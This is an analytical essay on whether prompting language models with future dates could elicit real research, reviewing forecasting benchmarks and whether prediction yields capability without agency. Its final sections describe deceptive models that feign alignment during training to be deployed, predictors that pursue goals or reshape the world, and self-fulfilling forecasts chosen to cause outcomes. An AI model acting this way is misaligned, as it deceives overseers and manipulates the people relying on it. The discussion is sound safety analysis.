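Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a model trained to imitate human writing could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He confirmed in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that this was all he meant, and he was right about that. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) also lists the point that human performance is not an upper bound on a model's. AI systems have since produced results that no human had. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor keys of that older size.

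The essay removes one reason to think that a predictor could never write anything that living authors couldn't. But it also supports the objection to future-dated prompts, because a model can only predict a results section well if it can somehow work out the results.

Several people replied that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals little about real models. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, agreed that the training task has no ceiling at human level, but argued that we can infer very little about what a model will learn from what the score would reward. He pointed out that some people try to predict lottery numbers, which tells us little about those people. A model has limited computing power and has to use it where it reduces prediction error most. If it meets a list of apparently random numbers, such as the 309 digits, it will probably treat them as random and use its capacity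 elsewhere.

Kulveit also compared models with brains, which constantly predict sensory input. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe, including the particle collisions that physicists study. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison and describes the brain as organizing itself by trying to predict the next piece of sense data. No brain predicts perfectly, but some people have still worked out the physics of those collisions. Training a system to predict neither guarantees that it can do research nor prevents it from doing so.

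Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thought it didn't mean much to call the task of GPT models superhumanly hard, because the models were nowhere near the upper limit of performance on it. He gave the example of a rock paper scissors game in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games hasn't done anything remarkable, since random play would do as well.

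In another exchange, about chess, a commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on human games would learn human chess, and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the details. If the training data always listed the winner before the moves, Shlomi argued, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when given a prompt that listed White as the winner.

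This prompt works like a future-dated one, with White's victory in place of the date, and it has a similar weakness. White can also win because Black blunders, which is far more common in human games than superhuman play. A predictor can therefore satisfy the prompt with ordinary moves for White and a mistake by Black.

### Fifty bits out of twenty thousand

The training score depends only weakly on insight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss on a 10,000-token paper averages 2 bits per token, or 20,000 bits in total. If the model gives the paper's key idea a probability of about one in 10^15 where it first appears, that idea accounts for about 50 bits, or 0.25 percent of the total loss.

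One improved model predicts the key idea with certainty but is otherwise unchanged, so its log loss is 19,950 bits. Another is no better at predicting the idea, but it has learned the field's phrasing and citation habits slightly better, which reduces its loss on everything else by 1 percent. Its total is about 19,800 bits, 150 lower than the first model's.

This happens because log loss gives every token the same weight. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, illustrated this with a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A human reader cares which country comes next, but the model gets just as much credit for predicting "rainy" or "capital". Ward A optimistically concluded that GPT-4 could rival people at the things they care about, even though its training had put no special emphasis on them.

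A model can also easily avoid the 50 bits of loss. Once the abstract has stated the idea, the model only has to follow it through the rest of the paper, which a competent reader can do without being able to discover the idea. The model may even know the idea before it reaches the abstract, because training documents come in mixed order and it may have read a later review of the discovery before the original paper. A low loss on a famous paper can therefore come from memory, and only results from after the training cutoff make a fair test.

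A model may eventually run out of easy ways to reduce its loss and have only the hard ones left to learn. Training still rewards a saving of 50 bits, and a skill that saves 50 bits on each of a million papers is well worth learning. But much of the 20,000 bits comes from authors choosing freely between equally good wordings, which no model can foresee. The key idea would therefore remain a small part of the score even for an excellent predictor, so a low loss is compatible with insight but only weak evidence of it.

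### Where the work could happen

Suppose a future-dated prompt did return a correct and genuinely new result. The computation behind it must have taken place somewhere.

It would suit supporters of the proposal best if the research happened during training, because it would be finished before anyone wrote the prompt. Combining scattered facts helps a model predict text, so a trained model may represent a connection that no author has written down, and a good prompt could bring it out. But training rewards only what helps to predict existing documents. None of them contains the answer to an unsolved problem, so a model could learn that answer only as a by-product of learning something else.

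The work could also happen within the computation for a single token. A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, each using the output of the one before. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-4 has 200 such steps, and contrasted this with text that people had crafted over hours or days. Each layer does many operations at once, so the model can recall and combine a lot of material in one pass. But serial research, like a long deduction, consists of steps that each need the result of the last, and a thousand such steps do not fit into 200 layers unless there is a shortcut.

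Written reasoning gets around this limit. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 200 layers each allow a chain of up to 2 million steps. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers again only through the written token, so the reasoning largely has to be in the text. Hubinger and colleagues expect such reasoning to let models solve problems they couldn't solve in a single pass. They add that the user then has to trust the reasoner the model is predicting at each step.

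Christiano proposed testing what such a model is doing by having it predict the outcome of a news story, and separately predict a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. These steps lead to correct conclusions in the model for the same reasons as in people, so a model that copies a researcher's steps seems to be doing research.

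A long chain of predicted steps can also go wrong. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* relayed an argument from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a model learns to continue human text, but when it generates a long text it mostly continues its own, and each token takes it a little further from the text it was trained on. In a chess commentary, for example, ChatGPT might write that a player had captured the queen when nobody had, and then continue as if the queen were gone. Another commenter replied that people also make such mistakes and correct them when they notice. Developers have since trained models to correct their mistakes in long written reasoning, so the problem is now less serious for them than for base models.

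Experiments are the one kind of work that a text predictor can't do at all. It can write up an experiment, but the data in the write-up will only be its expectation of what the data would be. Suppose the model gives a new training method a 70 percent chance of making AI systems more honest, and that a test of the method gives the right verdict nine times out of ten. If someone runs the test and it succeeds, the chance rises to

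P(works | success) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%

If the model merely writes a paper in which the test succeeds, the chance is still 70 percent. The model would write such a paper about 66 times out of 100 based on its own expectations, without any AI system having taken the test. The paper might contain the same tables and claims of statistical significance as a real one.

Papers with predicted results can be useful if the model's expectations are better than the user's, since reading a hundred of them indirectly shows what the model expects. Researchers have measured how often such expectations are right. But even a hundred predicted experiments don't provide the evidence that one real experiment would. Predicted mathematics can be more useful, because a valid proof establishes its theorem regardless of who or what wrote it.

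### Papers leave out the search

If a model has to do much of the work in written reasoning, a research paper is an odd thing to ask for, because it opens with an abstract that gives the result. The model has to commit to a result within the first few hundred tokens, before it has written any of the reasoning that might have led it to the right one. If the abstract is wrong, the rest of the paper will most likely argue well for the false conclusion, because published papers rarely refute their own abstracts.

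Shlomi saw a theoretical strength in the same habit. When a text states the answer before the working, a perfect predictor would have to solve the problem on the spot, which would make it an extraordinarily powerful problem-solver. But he thought nobody would get such a predictor from "GPT-9", because real architectures and training processes have limits.

Papers also omit most of the thinking that went into them. Very roughly, a researcher who thinks in words at 100 words a minute for 2,000 working hours a year produces 12 million words of thought. A paper of 10,000 tokens has about 7,500 words, so it is about 1,600 times shorter than one author's thoughts over a year, and it leaves out nearly all the failed attempts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing a model that a researcher has started a project and then asking for the outcome one year later. They note that the model must predict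 the researcher's hidden state over that year. If it outputs the outcome directly, it cannot write out any of those thoughts first.

A future-dated laboratory notebook or a long email correspondence between collaborators would be a better request, since both record a search as it happens. However, people publish far fewer notebooks than papers, so a model has had less training in predicting them.

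One reply to johnswentworth drops the distant date and proposes that the model predict a researcher who repeatedly wakes up at about the same moment, with no memory of earlier rounds but with a written record of all the work so far. Each round adds to the record, and the model can occasionally ask the real researcher whether its predictions are still on track. This scheme lets serial research build up over many rounds, and it is explicit that the research happens in the model's predictions.

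### What supporters can answer

Supporters can accept the argument and keep the proposal, because the prompt needs to elicit an ability the model already has, not create a new one. On this reading, the method works only if the model does the research itself, which a strong enough model may be able to do. But supporters can then no longer describe the method as a way to get research from a system that isn't doing any, and they have to ask again whether a model that does the research would be an agent.

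They can also reply that predicting researchers takes much less computation than simulating them. johnswentworth contrasts the ideal simulation, which would run copies of actual researchers' minds for a long time in a stable environment, with a language model, which only has to predict what they write. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things only roughly, because each added detail improves the predictions less. To write a textbook from 2067, a model needn't work out incidental details of the preceding decades, such as who lost which grant.

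This reply is right, but a predictor can skip the least work where the research is hardest. As one commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* put it, you can predict things without simulating them, but the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the closer it has to come to a simulation. It takes very little work to predict that a field will still exist in 2067 and what its textbooks will look like, but predicting the central theorem of chapter 4 takes as much work as finding the theorem. A model can skip the researchers' dead ends only if it can recognize them without following them, which is a large part of being a good researcher.

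A simple bound describes what a date can still do. Leaving luck aside,

level of the output ≤ min(level of the predicted author, level the model can reach)

A later date can lead the model to predict a more capable author without making the model itself more capable. The heading therefore matters when the predicted author is less capable than the model. A model that can factor 8,051 into 83 × 97 might still print the wrong factors under a heading that suggests a failing pupil's homework, and the right ones under the heading of a textbook. With RSA-2048, the limit is the model's own ability. Moving the date from 2060 to 3000 makes the paper more likely to include two factors, but they will still be wrong.

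## How well do language models predict research that has not been written?

Researchers usually measure how well language models predict unseen research by testing them on papers published after the model's training cutoff. The tests differ mainly in how much of the answer the model is given. In the easiest tests, the model picks between two possible results. In harder ones, it predicts what a field will work on next, and in a few it has to produce the new idea or result itself. Someone who prompts a model for a textbook from 2067 has no candidate theorems to offer it, so the proposal depends on the model being able to produce the content itself.

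### Picking a winner

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), language models scored well above 171 neuroscientists on a test called BrainBench. For each question, they had to pick the real abstract from two versions of a published one, the original and a copy with altered results. The alterations were small, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which reused 100 of the questions, gives the example of changing "decreases" to "increases".

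GPT-4 also did well at forecasting numbers. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked it to forecast the effect sizes in one large study of emotions, gender and social perception. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. In both tests, people had already designed the experiments and written the questions, so the model had very little to supply, at most one bit of information for each choice between two abstracts.

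The test closest to AI research uses pairs of competing methods. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took two ideas from the same paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked a model which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, whose training cutoff was 1 June 2024, on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers from before that date. It was right 77 percent of the time on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea from after the cutoff, and 63.6 percent of the time on a set of unpublished ideas.

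Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got 51.9 percent even with the best of ten prompts, and the researchers concluded that ordinary models do no better than random guessing. This slightly understates the models' ability. Each model saw every pair twice, in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong, so pure guessing would score about 25 percent. But fine-tuning on a few thousand examples with known outcomes brought out or taught an ability that the prompts had not, which counts somewhat against a proposal that relies on a prompt.

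The comparison with people rests on only 45 pairs, all about language processing. The system got 29 right (64.4 percent), and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9 percent). The humans got 27 if only the best expert on each topic is counted. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a later paper, reports that small fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models at such comparisons, which suggests that a large model isn't necessary for this skill.

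Alignment research looks harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and recorded which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, whereas humans agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. The researchers' preferences may be wrong, since nobody had carried out both proposals to see which worked.

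Language models predict less accurately when they aren't given answers to choose from. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some are multiple-choice, and others require an explanation or a number. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones.

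The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80 percent on those they considered predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of their stated confidence. A textbook written by such a model would contain some correct predictions, but readers could not identify them from its tone.

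### Guessing a direction

Forecasting what a field will do next seems closer to the proposal, and some scores are very high. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent literature on one of 52 machine-learning topics and asked for five research ideas. Another model then checked whether any ideas matched papers from roughly the next four months. Over 624 rounds, at least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched a paper 48.7 percent of the time when it was given recent abstracts, and 75.6 percent when it was given a one-paragraph summary of the field. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95.4 percent with the summary.

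Qwen2.5-14B's large lead over GPT-4.1 is more likely due to vaguer forecasts than to a better understanding of the future of machine learning. A separate model, which saw no later papers, consistently rated Qwen2.5's ideas as broader, and the broadest ideas in the study matched later papers about twice as often as the most specific ones (40.6 against 20.5 percent). A forecast that people will work on making language models more reliable will almost certainly find a match when it is compared with an average of 313 new papers. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the gap this explains, and they note that a match may be a small continuation of existing work.

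A program may not need a language model to predict the direction of research. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared how well several systems found questions that astronomers later took up. A pipeline without a language model found such questions at every cutoff date, while simply prompting a model did not do so reliably. The comparison included only one prompting strategy and one family of models, but the finding agrees with *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which predicted how much attention 202 AI topics would gain or lose over a year. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line gave predictions that correlated at 0.52 with the real changes.

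Ajith and colleagues also set a much more specific task. A model received the titles and abstracts of the few references that mattered most to a future paper, and had to write that paper's title and abstract. Another model scored the similarity from 1 to 10. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, a copy of one of the references chosen at random scored 4.31, and a random paper from the same broad category scored 1.27. GPT-5 scored 5.64, a little under a quarter of the way from the copied reference to the paraphrase.

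The references are also a large hint, because the researchers chose them with the idea already in mind. In one example, the references included papers on unanswerable questions and on how a model's internal states represent truth. The real paper proposed finding a direction in those states that marks a question as unanswerable. A GPT-5 agent with access to the earlier literature proposed nearly the same thing under the name "Answerability Directions" and scored 9. The match is impressive, but the references had nearly stated the idea. The agent's abstract also reported that the method reduced false answers in experiments the agent had not run.

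Ajith and colleagues then chained their systems together to write a year of imaginary AI papers, adding each one to the literature available for the next. Compared with real papers from the same period, the imaginary ones were less varied and became less novel as the year went on. They grew more like each other rather than drifting back towards the old human papers. A model that predicts decades of research in this way might end up elaborating on its first few ideas.

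### Producing the content

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, come closest to measuring whether a model could have had someone else's idea. They measured how many bits of help a model needs to arrive at the core idea of each of 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. The model writes a series of multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to every answer. A second model, which has seen a summary of the paper, selects the right answers. The number of bits is the first model's total log loss on the selected answers, so three answers with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. At the end, a judge decides whether the idea the first model proposes is essentially the same as the paper's.

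The cost also sets a minimum for how often the model would succeed alone. If it answered its own questions at random, using the same probabilities, it would follow the same path with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. In general, for a cost of K bits,

P(the model reaches the idea without help) ≥ 2^(−K)

Claude Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits, with a median of 69.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^21. A mixture of three leading models lowered the median to 55.8 bits. The probabilities implied by both figures are minimums, since a model could reach the same idea by paths the guide never tried.

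Even if the estimate of 1 in 10^21 is correct, the models could still have good ideas. A good composer has almost no chance of writing the particular tune that another composer will release next month. The usefulness of future-dated prompts depends on how many different answers would work. If a hundred unrelated methods would make a future AI system honest, a model could miss the one that people eventually find and still be useful by finding another. But if only one answer would work, as with the factors of RSA-2048, the user has to rely on the small chance that the model produces it.

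Claude Opus 5 needed an average of 72 bits of information for each paper it recovered. About 15 of those bits identified the field and the type of contribution, but these questions gave every option equal probability, so that figure reflects the number of options rather than the model's foresight. Almost 44 bits supplied missing key terms, and in some cases the model needed the first letters of a word before it could guess the concept. The models could reach the right area with relatively few bits, but usually didn't think of the central concept.

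Further training helped far more than extra thinking. In tests on 40 earlier papers, with a judge that required only the right direction, GLM 5.2 needed a median of 100.6 bits and GLM 5.3 needed 53.4. Both come from the same base model, so the improvement came from post-training. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort to the maximum worsened its median from 45.0 bits to 54.6. These results are not encouraging for plans to prompt a base model directly, though nobody measured the base model.

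*Priced Guidance* requires only an idea, and the judge accepts it even if the model has no reason to think it would work. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) required exact answers. They fine-tuned open models to write chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and to propose changes to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. An output counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched an entry in a test set from after the model's cutoff.

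The models did make such discoveries, and made more of them when the training data contained more facts that occurred exactly once. The explanation comes from an old statistical rule: if a large share of the species in a sample turn up only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. A model trained on such data gives more probability to statements it has never seen. Some of these will be true, and the others are what people usually call hallucinations. For candidates that the training data makes plausible without settling, Uzunoglu and colleagues derive

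expected discoveries / expected false statements = γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the average chance that a candidate is true, weighted by how often the model proposes it. If γ is 1/10, the model writes nine false statements for each discovery. A more cautious choice of candidates improves the ratio, but the discoveries become more incremental.

The model did produce content in this case, and the result is the best evidence here for the proposal's central assumption. But the case is narrow, because a chemical formula is short, the researchers had many existing formulas to train on, and the prompt specified exactly which properties the material should have. A user who wants alignment research from 2050 can't specify it that exactly.

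### Leakage, and models trained only on old text

All of these results assume that the answers were not already in the model's training data. Leakage occurs when that data includes later text that was supposed to be excluded. *Priced Guidance* left out any paper that one of its models could recall from the title. Ajith and colleagues compared models with different training cutoffs and found that overlap with the test period made little difference. GPT-5.2, whose training data may include some of the papers, scored 5.60, slightly below GPT-5.

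Tests for memorisation can give wrong results. A reader of *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post about testing models on AI safety papers, noticed that one of its charts listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper published two months after the model was released.

The papers in these studies are at most a year or two beyond the cutoff, and most papers are small advances on earlier ones. The history of science has much larger advances, but a modern model's training data already describes them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this exposure matters. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick the true reinterpretation from two candidates in five episodes, three from the history of science and two that the researchers had made up. It was right 87 percent of the time with the names left in, but only 48 percent of the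 time, about chance, when the names were replaced. Even with the names replaced, it always got relativity right, because the formula identified the episode.

Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on text from before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's 1936 account of computing machines. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. These would be good tests of the proposal, but the announcement gives no results for them.

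Talkie reportedly predicts descriptions of historical events less well when the events happened after its cutoff, especially in the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured a similar loss in several models. TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, needed 1.235 bits per byte to predict text from before its cutoff and 1.604 for text from after it, an increase of 30 percent. The increase was 41 percent for talkie and 42 percent for Llama 3.1, a modern model. These percentages do not rank the models' foresight, because their cutoffs differ. They are also weak evidence about discovery, because ordinary changes in vocabulary and subject would raise them too.

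Among talkie's results, the closest to a later invention is a short Python function. Talkie was given some examples of Python, a language from the 1990s, and a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. It wrote the function that decodes the message by changing one character, a plus to a minus. All of its correct programs were either one line long or slight changes to an example.

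Keeping later text out of these models is difficult. Publishers add modern introductions and footnotes to old books, libraries record wrong dates, and software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. An earlier version of talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's legislation, and the current one has information about the United Nations. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 also includes some data from after 1900, so its developers trained a separate one for physics.

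Old-text models are also weak. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists training sets of 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM and 80 billion for the Ranke-4B models, whose cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946. Talkie was trained on 260 billion, and Levine and colleagues hope to collect over a trillion, which they think would be enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. If talkie failed to invent the Turing machine, we would learn little about what a frontier model could do with today's literature, and if it succeeded, we would first suspect that later text had leaked into its training data.

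### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a later date in the prompt improves the research that a model writes. Some studies have used future-dated prompts. *Time-R1* (2025) prompts a model to write news headlines and summaries from the perspective of a given future date, and Pham and Cunningham used stories set in the future to predict prizes and economic figures. Neither tried to get a proof or a research method this way.

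The experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers would take one model, preferably a base model, and a list of problems that people solved after its training cutoff. They would write a heading for each problem and vary only the date: no date, one year before the cutoff, or one, five or twenty-five years after it. The date before the cutoff is a control, because any date might make a heading look more like a formal publication. They would give each version of a heading the same number of samples and the same amount of computation.

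The choice of problems matters most. People should have worked on them for years before the cutoff, so that the solution isn't the obvious next step, and a correct answer should be easy to recognise. The Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, would be a good choice. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that frontier models contributed to a counterexample in 2026, and software can check it by direct calculation. The heading would have to be neutral, since "A Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture" gives away that the conjecture is false. For alignment, the problems could be about training methods, and graders could run the method the model proposes.

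Graders should not know which heading produced a text. A model that continues a paper from 2050 will probably include invented years and references, so an editor would have to remove them all before grading.

The number of samples needed depends on how likely the model considers the date to be real. In the earlier invented example, a future date raised the chance of a real advance from 2 percent to 18.2 percent if the model gave the date a high probability of being real, but only to 3.8 percent if it gave it a low one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need roughly 50 samples per heading in the first case and 1,360 in the second. For hard problems, the success rate might be too low to estimate by counting successes. The researchers could then use the method from *Priced Guidance* to measure how many bits of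 help the model needs to reach a known solution under each heading. If it needed 5 fewer bits under the future date, that would suggest the date had made the known solution about 32 times more likely.

A failure could mean that the model treated the date as false or that it could not solve the problem whatever the heading. To tell these apart, the researchers should also ask a post-trained version of the same model to solve each problem directly, with the same budget. If that version solves a problem that the original model failed under the dated heading, then further training and a direct request brought out an ability that the future-dated prompt did not.

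Old-text models would make it possible to test dates long after their training data ends. A user could give talkie a heading from 1936 or 1950 and compare the continuation with what people published that year, which can't yet be done with a modern model and a 2050 heading. The comparison would at least show whether a model from 1930 moves towards the real ideas of 1950 when given a 1950 heading, or still writes 1930 physics.

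## Does the method use capability without agency?

A model needs much of a good researcher's ability to write useful research dated 2050. Supporters of future-dated prompts hope it can have that ability without agency, meaning it doesn't choose its outputs for their effects on the world. They want to avoid agency because a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources, which make the goal easier to reach. A system that only predicts text would not have those reasons.

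### Likelihood instead of optimality

The claim rests on the point of Jose's paperclip example in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, that a predictor ranks outcomes by likelihood and not by how well they serve a goal. A predictor draws its text from

P(text | prompt)

An agent instead picks the text that maximises

E(U | people read the text)

where U measures how well the results serve its goal. Suppose each has to write a paper on making AI systems honest. An agent whose goal is to convince its readers looks through the papers it could write and picks the most persuasive one, even if the central claim is false. If no researcher would write such a paper, a predictor gives it almost no probability, however persuasive it is.

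Janus's essay *Simulators* (2022), published on the website of the AI company Conjecture, separates the model from the agents it depicts. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to two people with opposing plans and to a rock. GPT can write a scene in which two characters scheme against each other, and either character can fail if that makes the story more likely. It stops simulating both when the scene ends. If the model shared a villain's goals, we would expect its villains to win more often than villains do in books.

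According to what Janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can depict agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of its own ability. It is reassuring that the model need not share the goals of the agents it depicts, but the text it produces may still be what an author with terrible goals would write.

Janus and Jose describe what a predictor would be like, but developers still have to train one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is the easiest objective to instil. They compare how much information a network that already has a good model of the world must store about its objective. "Predict the next token" takes very little, while "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot, because human preferences are complicated and even a pointer to them has to distinguish them from everything else in the world.

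The comparison matters because training could instead produce a deceptive model. Such a model has a simple goal of its own, works out what its developers want, and provides it during training so that they will deploy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human preferences take 1,000 bits to specify, while prediction and the deceptive model's own goal take 20 bits each. If training favours simpler networks, deception has a 980-bit advantage when developers train for human preferences and no advantage when they train for prediction.

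Hubinger and colleagues add that text prediction scores each token separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for planning far ahead. Training on text prediction also does little, at first, to make the model learn about its own situation, which it would have to understand to deceive anyone.

The main weakness they see is that "predict" is incomplete. The model also has to store some idea of which data it is predicting and how that idea extends to unfamiliar cases. They concede that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be a shorter way to fill this gap than an accurate description of how people collect training data. The gap matters more for future-dated prompts than for most uses of a model, because a forum post from 2050 is about as unfamiliar a case as a user could pick.

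### What training might find instead

In 2021, one person replying to the 2067 textbook prompt expected training to produce a general, goal-directed reasoner more easily than a predictor. The disagreement with Hubinger and colleagues is partly about what to measure. They compare the objectives and assume that every candidate has an equally good model of the world. The 2021 reply compares whole algorithms, and a compact reasoner might well be simpler than a faithful model of one man. Nobody has measured the simplicity of either the objectives or the whole algorithms. A low loss can't show which kind of system training has produced, because a goal-seeking process that predicts the training text perfectly has the same loss as an honest predictor. Jose himself says the reasons for expecting a predictor rather than an optimiser aren't strong.

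Even an honest predictor has to do some planning. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of predicting what will appear on the Alignment Forum tomorrow. A model can't work through the entire world to do this, so it has to decide where to use its limited computation. They accept that this makes a competent predictor a kind of optimiser. This isn't yet agency in the sense used here, because the model is choosing what to compute rather than what to bring about.

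They describe two ways this planning could become dangerous. A predictor that needs to solve a hard subproblem might search through possible algorithms, then find and run one that has goals of its own. A well-meaning agent would try to avoid this because the results could be bad, but a predictor has no stake in them. The model might also draw the boundary of its "own resources" in the wrong place. If it treats the rest of the world as something to compute with, it could start rearranging the world to improve its predictions. Testing for this is difficult because the test would have to fool the model about its situation.

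One precaution is to have the model reason in many small written steps, each too short to contain a whole search over algorithms, and check the steps for such searches. This would help only while the model is better at detecting a search than at hiding one inside a single step. If a model can predict research only by doing much of it, harder research requires more internal planning, so the claim of capability without agency is weakest for the difficult research that people most want.

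### Goals in the text

A model without goals can still write text that serves somebody's goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model trained on their text learns how people pursue goals through language. A predicted researcher from 2050 may want tenure, or may have spent twenty years defending one approach. That researcher's predicted paper will probably make the approach look good and leave out its failures, as such papers do now.

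Readers of human papers already cope with this, and a document can affect the world only through its readers. The risk grows when the predicted author can do more than write a document. Janus describes a prompt that tells GPT it is a desperate smuggler. GPT then plans whom to contact, how to pay the first bribe and how to get a visa. If a user connected such a model to an email account, it would send the messages whether or not the model itself wanted anything smuggled. Janus cites another writer's observation that a model's actions can be those of an agent that kills you even if the model doesn't care about their consequences.

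This affects which kind of future-dated prompt a user should choose. A finished paper is a single piece of writing. A simulated researcher who keeps a notebook for months, plans experiments and revises the plan after each result behaves like an agent for as long as the notebook continues. But the notebook is also the better format for research that takes many steps, because it leaves room for the reasoning. (If the predicted author is a hostile AI system, even a single document may be dangerous.)

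### Acting on a prediction

People who ask for a predicted research paper intend to act on it, and some critics think that this alone turns the predictor into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a related system without agency, called Scientist AI, that would explain the world and answer questions about it. One commenter made this argument in a forum discussion of the paper, objecting that the system is an agent if you plan to run the experiments it suggests or follow its advice in any way.

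The best reply in the thread was that an agent's outputs depend on how people will respond to them. An agent that wants a certain result has to say one thing to a reader who will obey and another to a reader who will do the opposite. A predictor's outputs depend on a criterion such as truth, which stays the same whatever the reader does next, so a weather forecast doesn't become an agent when someone takes an umbrella because of it.

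This seems right, with two qualifications. First, a user can build an agent out of a predictor by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it, and feeding back the result, as Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge. A single future-dated prompt is far from such a loop, but a laboratory that runs the predicted experiments and then prompts for the next paper is closer to one. Second, when predictions are self-fulfilling, what is true does depend on how readers respond. The reply set this case aside in a footnote.

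### How a prediction can make itself true

Hubinger and colleagues explain the problem with stock prices:

1. Developers train a model on old prices and news, and then ask it for the price of a stock a year from now.
2. The model has learned that its users trade on its predictions.
3. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls.
4. If it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price rises.

Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the model should give. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a prediction a fixed point, because it equals what the predictor believes given that it has made that prediction. If p is the announced probability of a fall and f(p) is the real probability once people have heard the announcement, a fixed point satisfies

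p = f(p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two fixed points, at 30 percent and 95 percent. At 30 percent, the outcome is quite uncertain and the expected log loss is 0.88 bits. At 95 percent, the announcement causes a panic, so the outcome is nearly certain and the expected loss is 0.29 bits. A model that chose between them by expected score would announce the 95 percent forecast and so cause the crash.

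The model might not even report the true probability of the crash. Suppose that announcing 99 percent raises the real probability to 97 percent. The announcement is slightly too high, but the expected loss falls to 0.21 bits because the outcome has become more certain. A model that picks its predictions this way has agency by the definition used here, although its only goal is to predict well.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that this would push the world towards predictability, which is often bad. They point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers can't be relied on to resist this push either. For example, every shareholder may want the price to stay up, but each is still better off selling once a fall looks likely.

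It is unclear whether training on old text would produce a model that does this. Jose argues that it wouldn't, because a model that accounted for its own influence would make worse predictions about text that people had already written, and training would correct this. Hubinger and colleagues reply, in effect, that training contains no examples either way, because it includes no documents that a prediction influenced and none that a prediction should have influenced but didn't.

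They have the stronger argument. Training would correct a model that thought it could change old documents. But a model that knows old documents are fixed, and considers its influence only when asked about the future, makes no mistakes for training to correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how such a model could arise without anyone intending it, if it has learned to search through possible predictions and choose among them by expected score.

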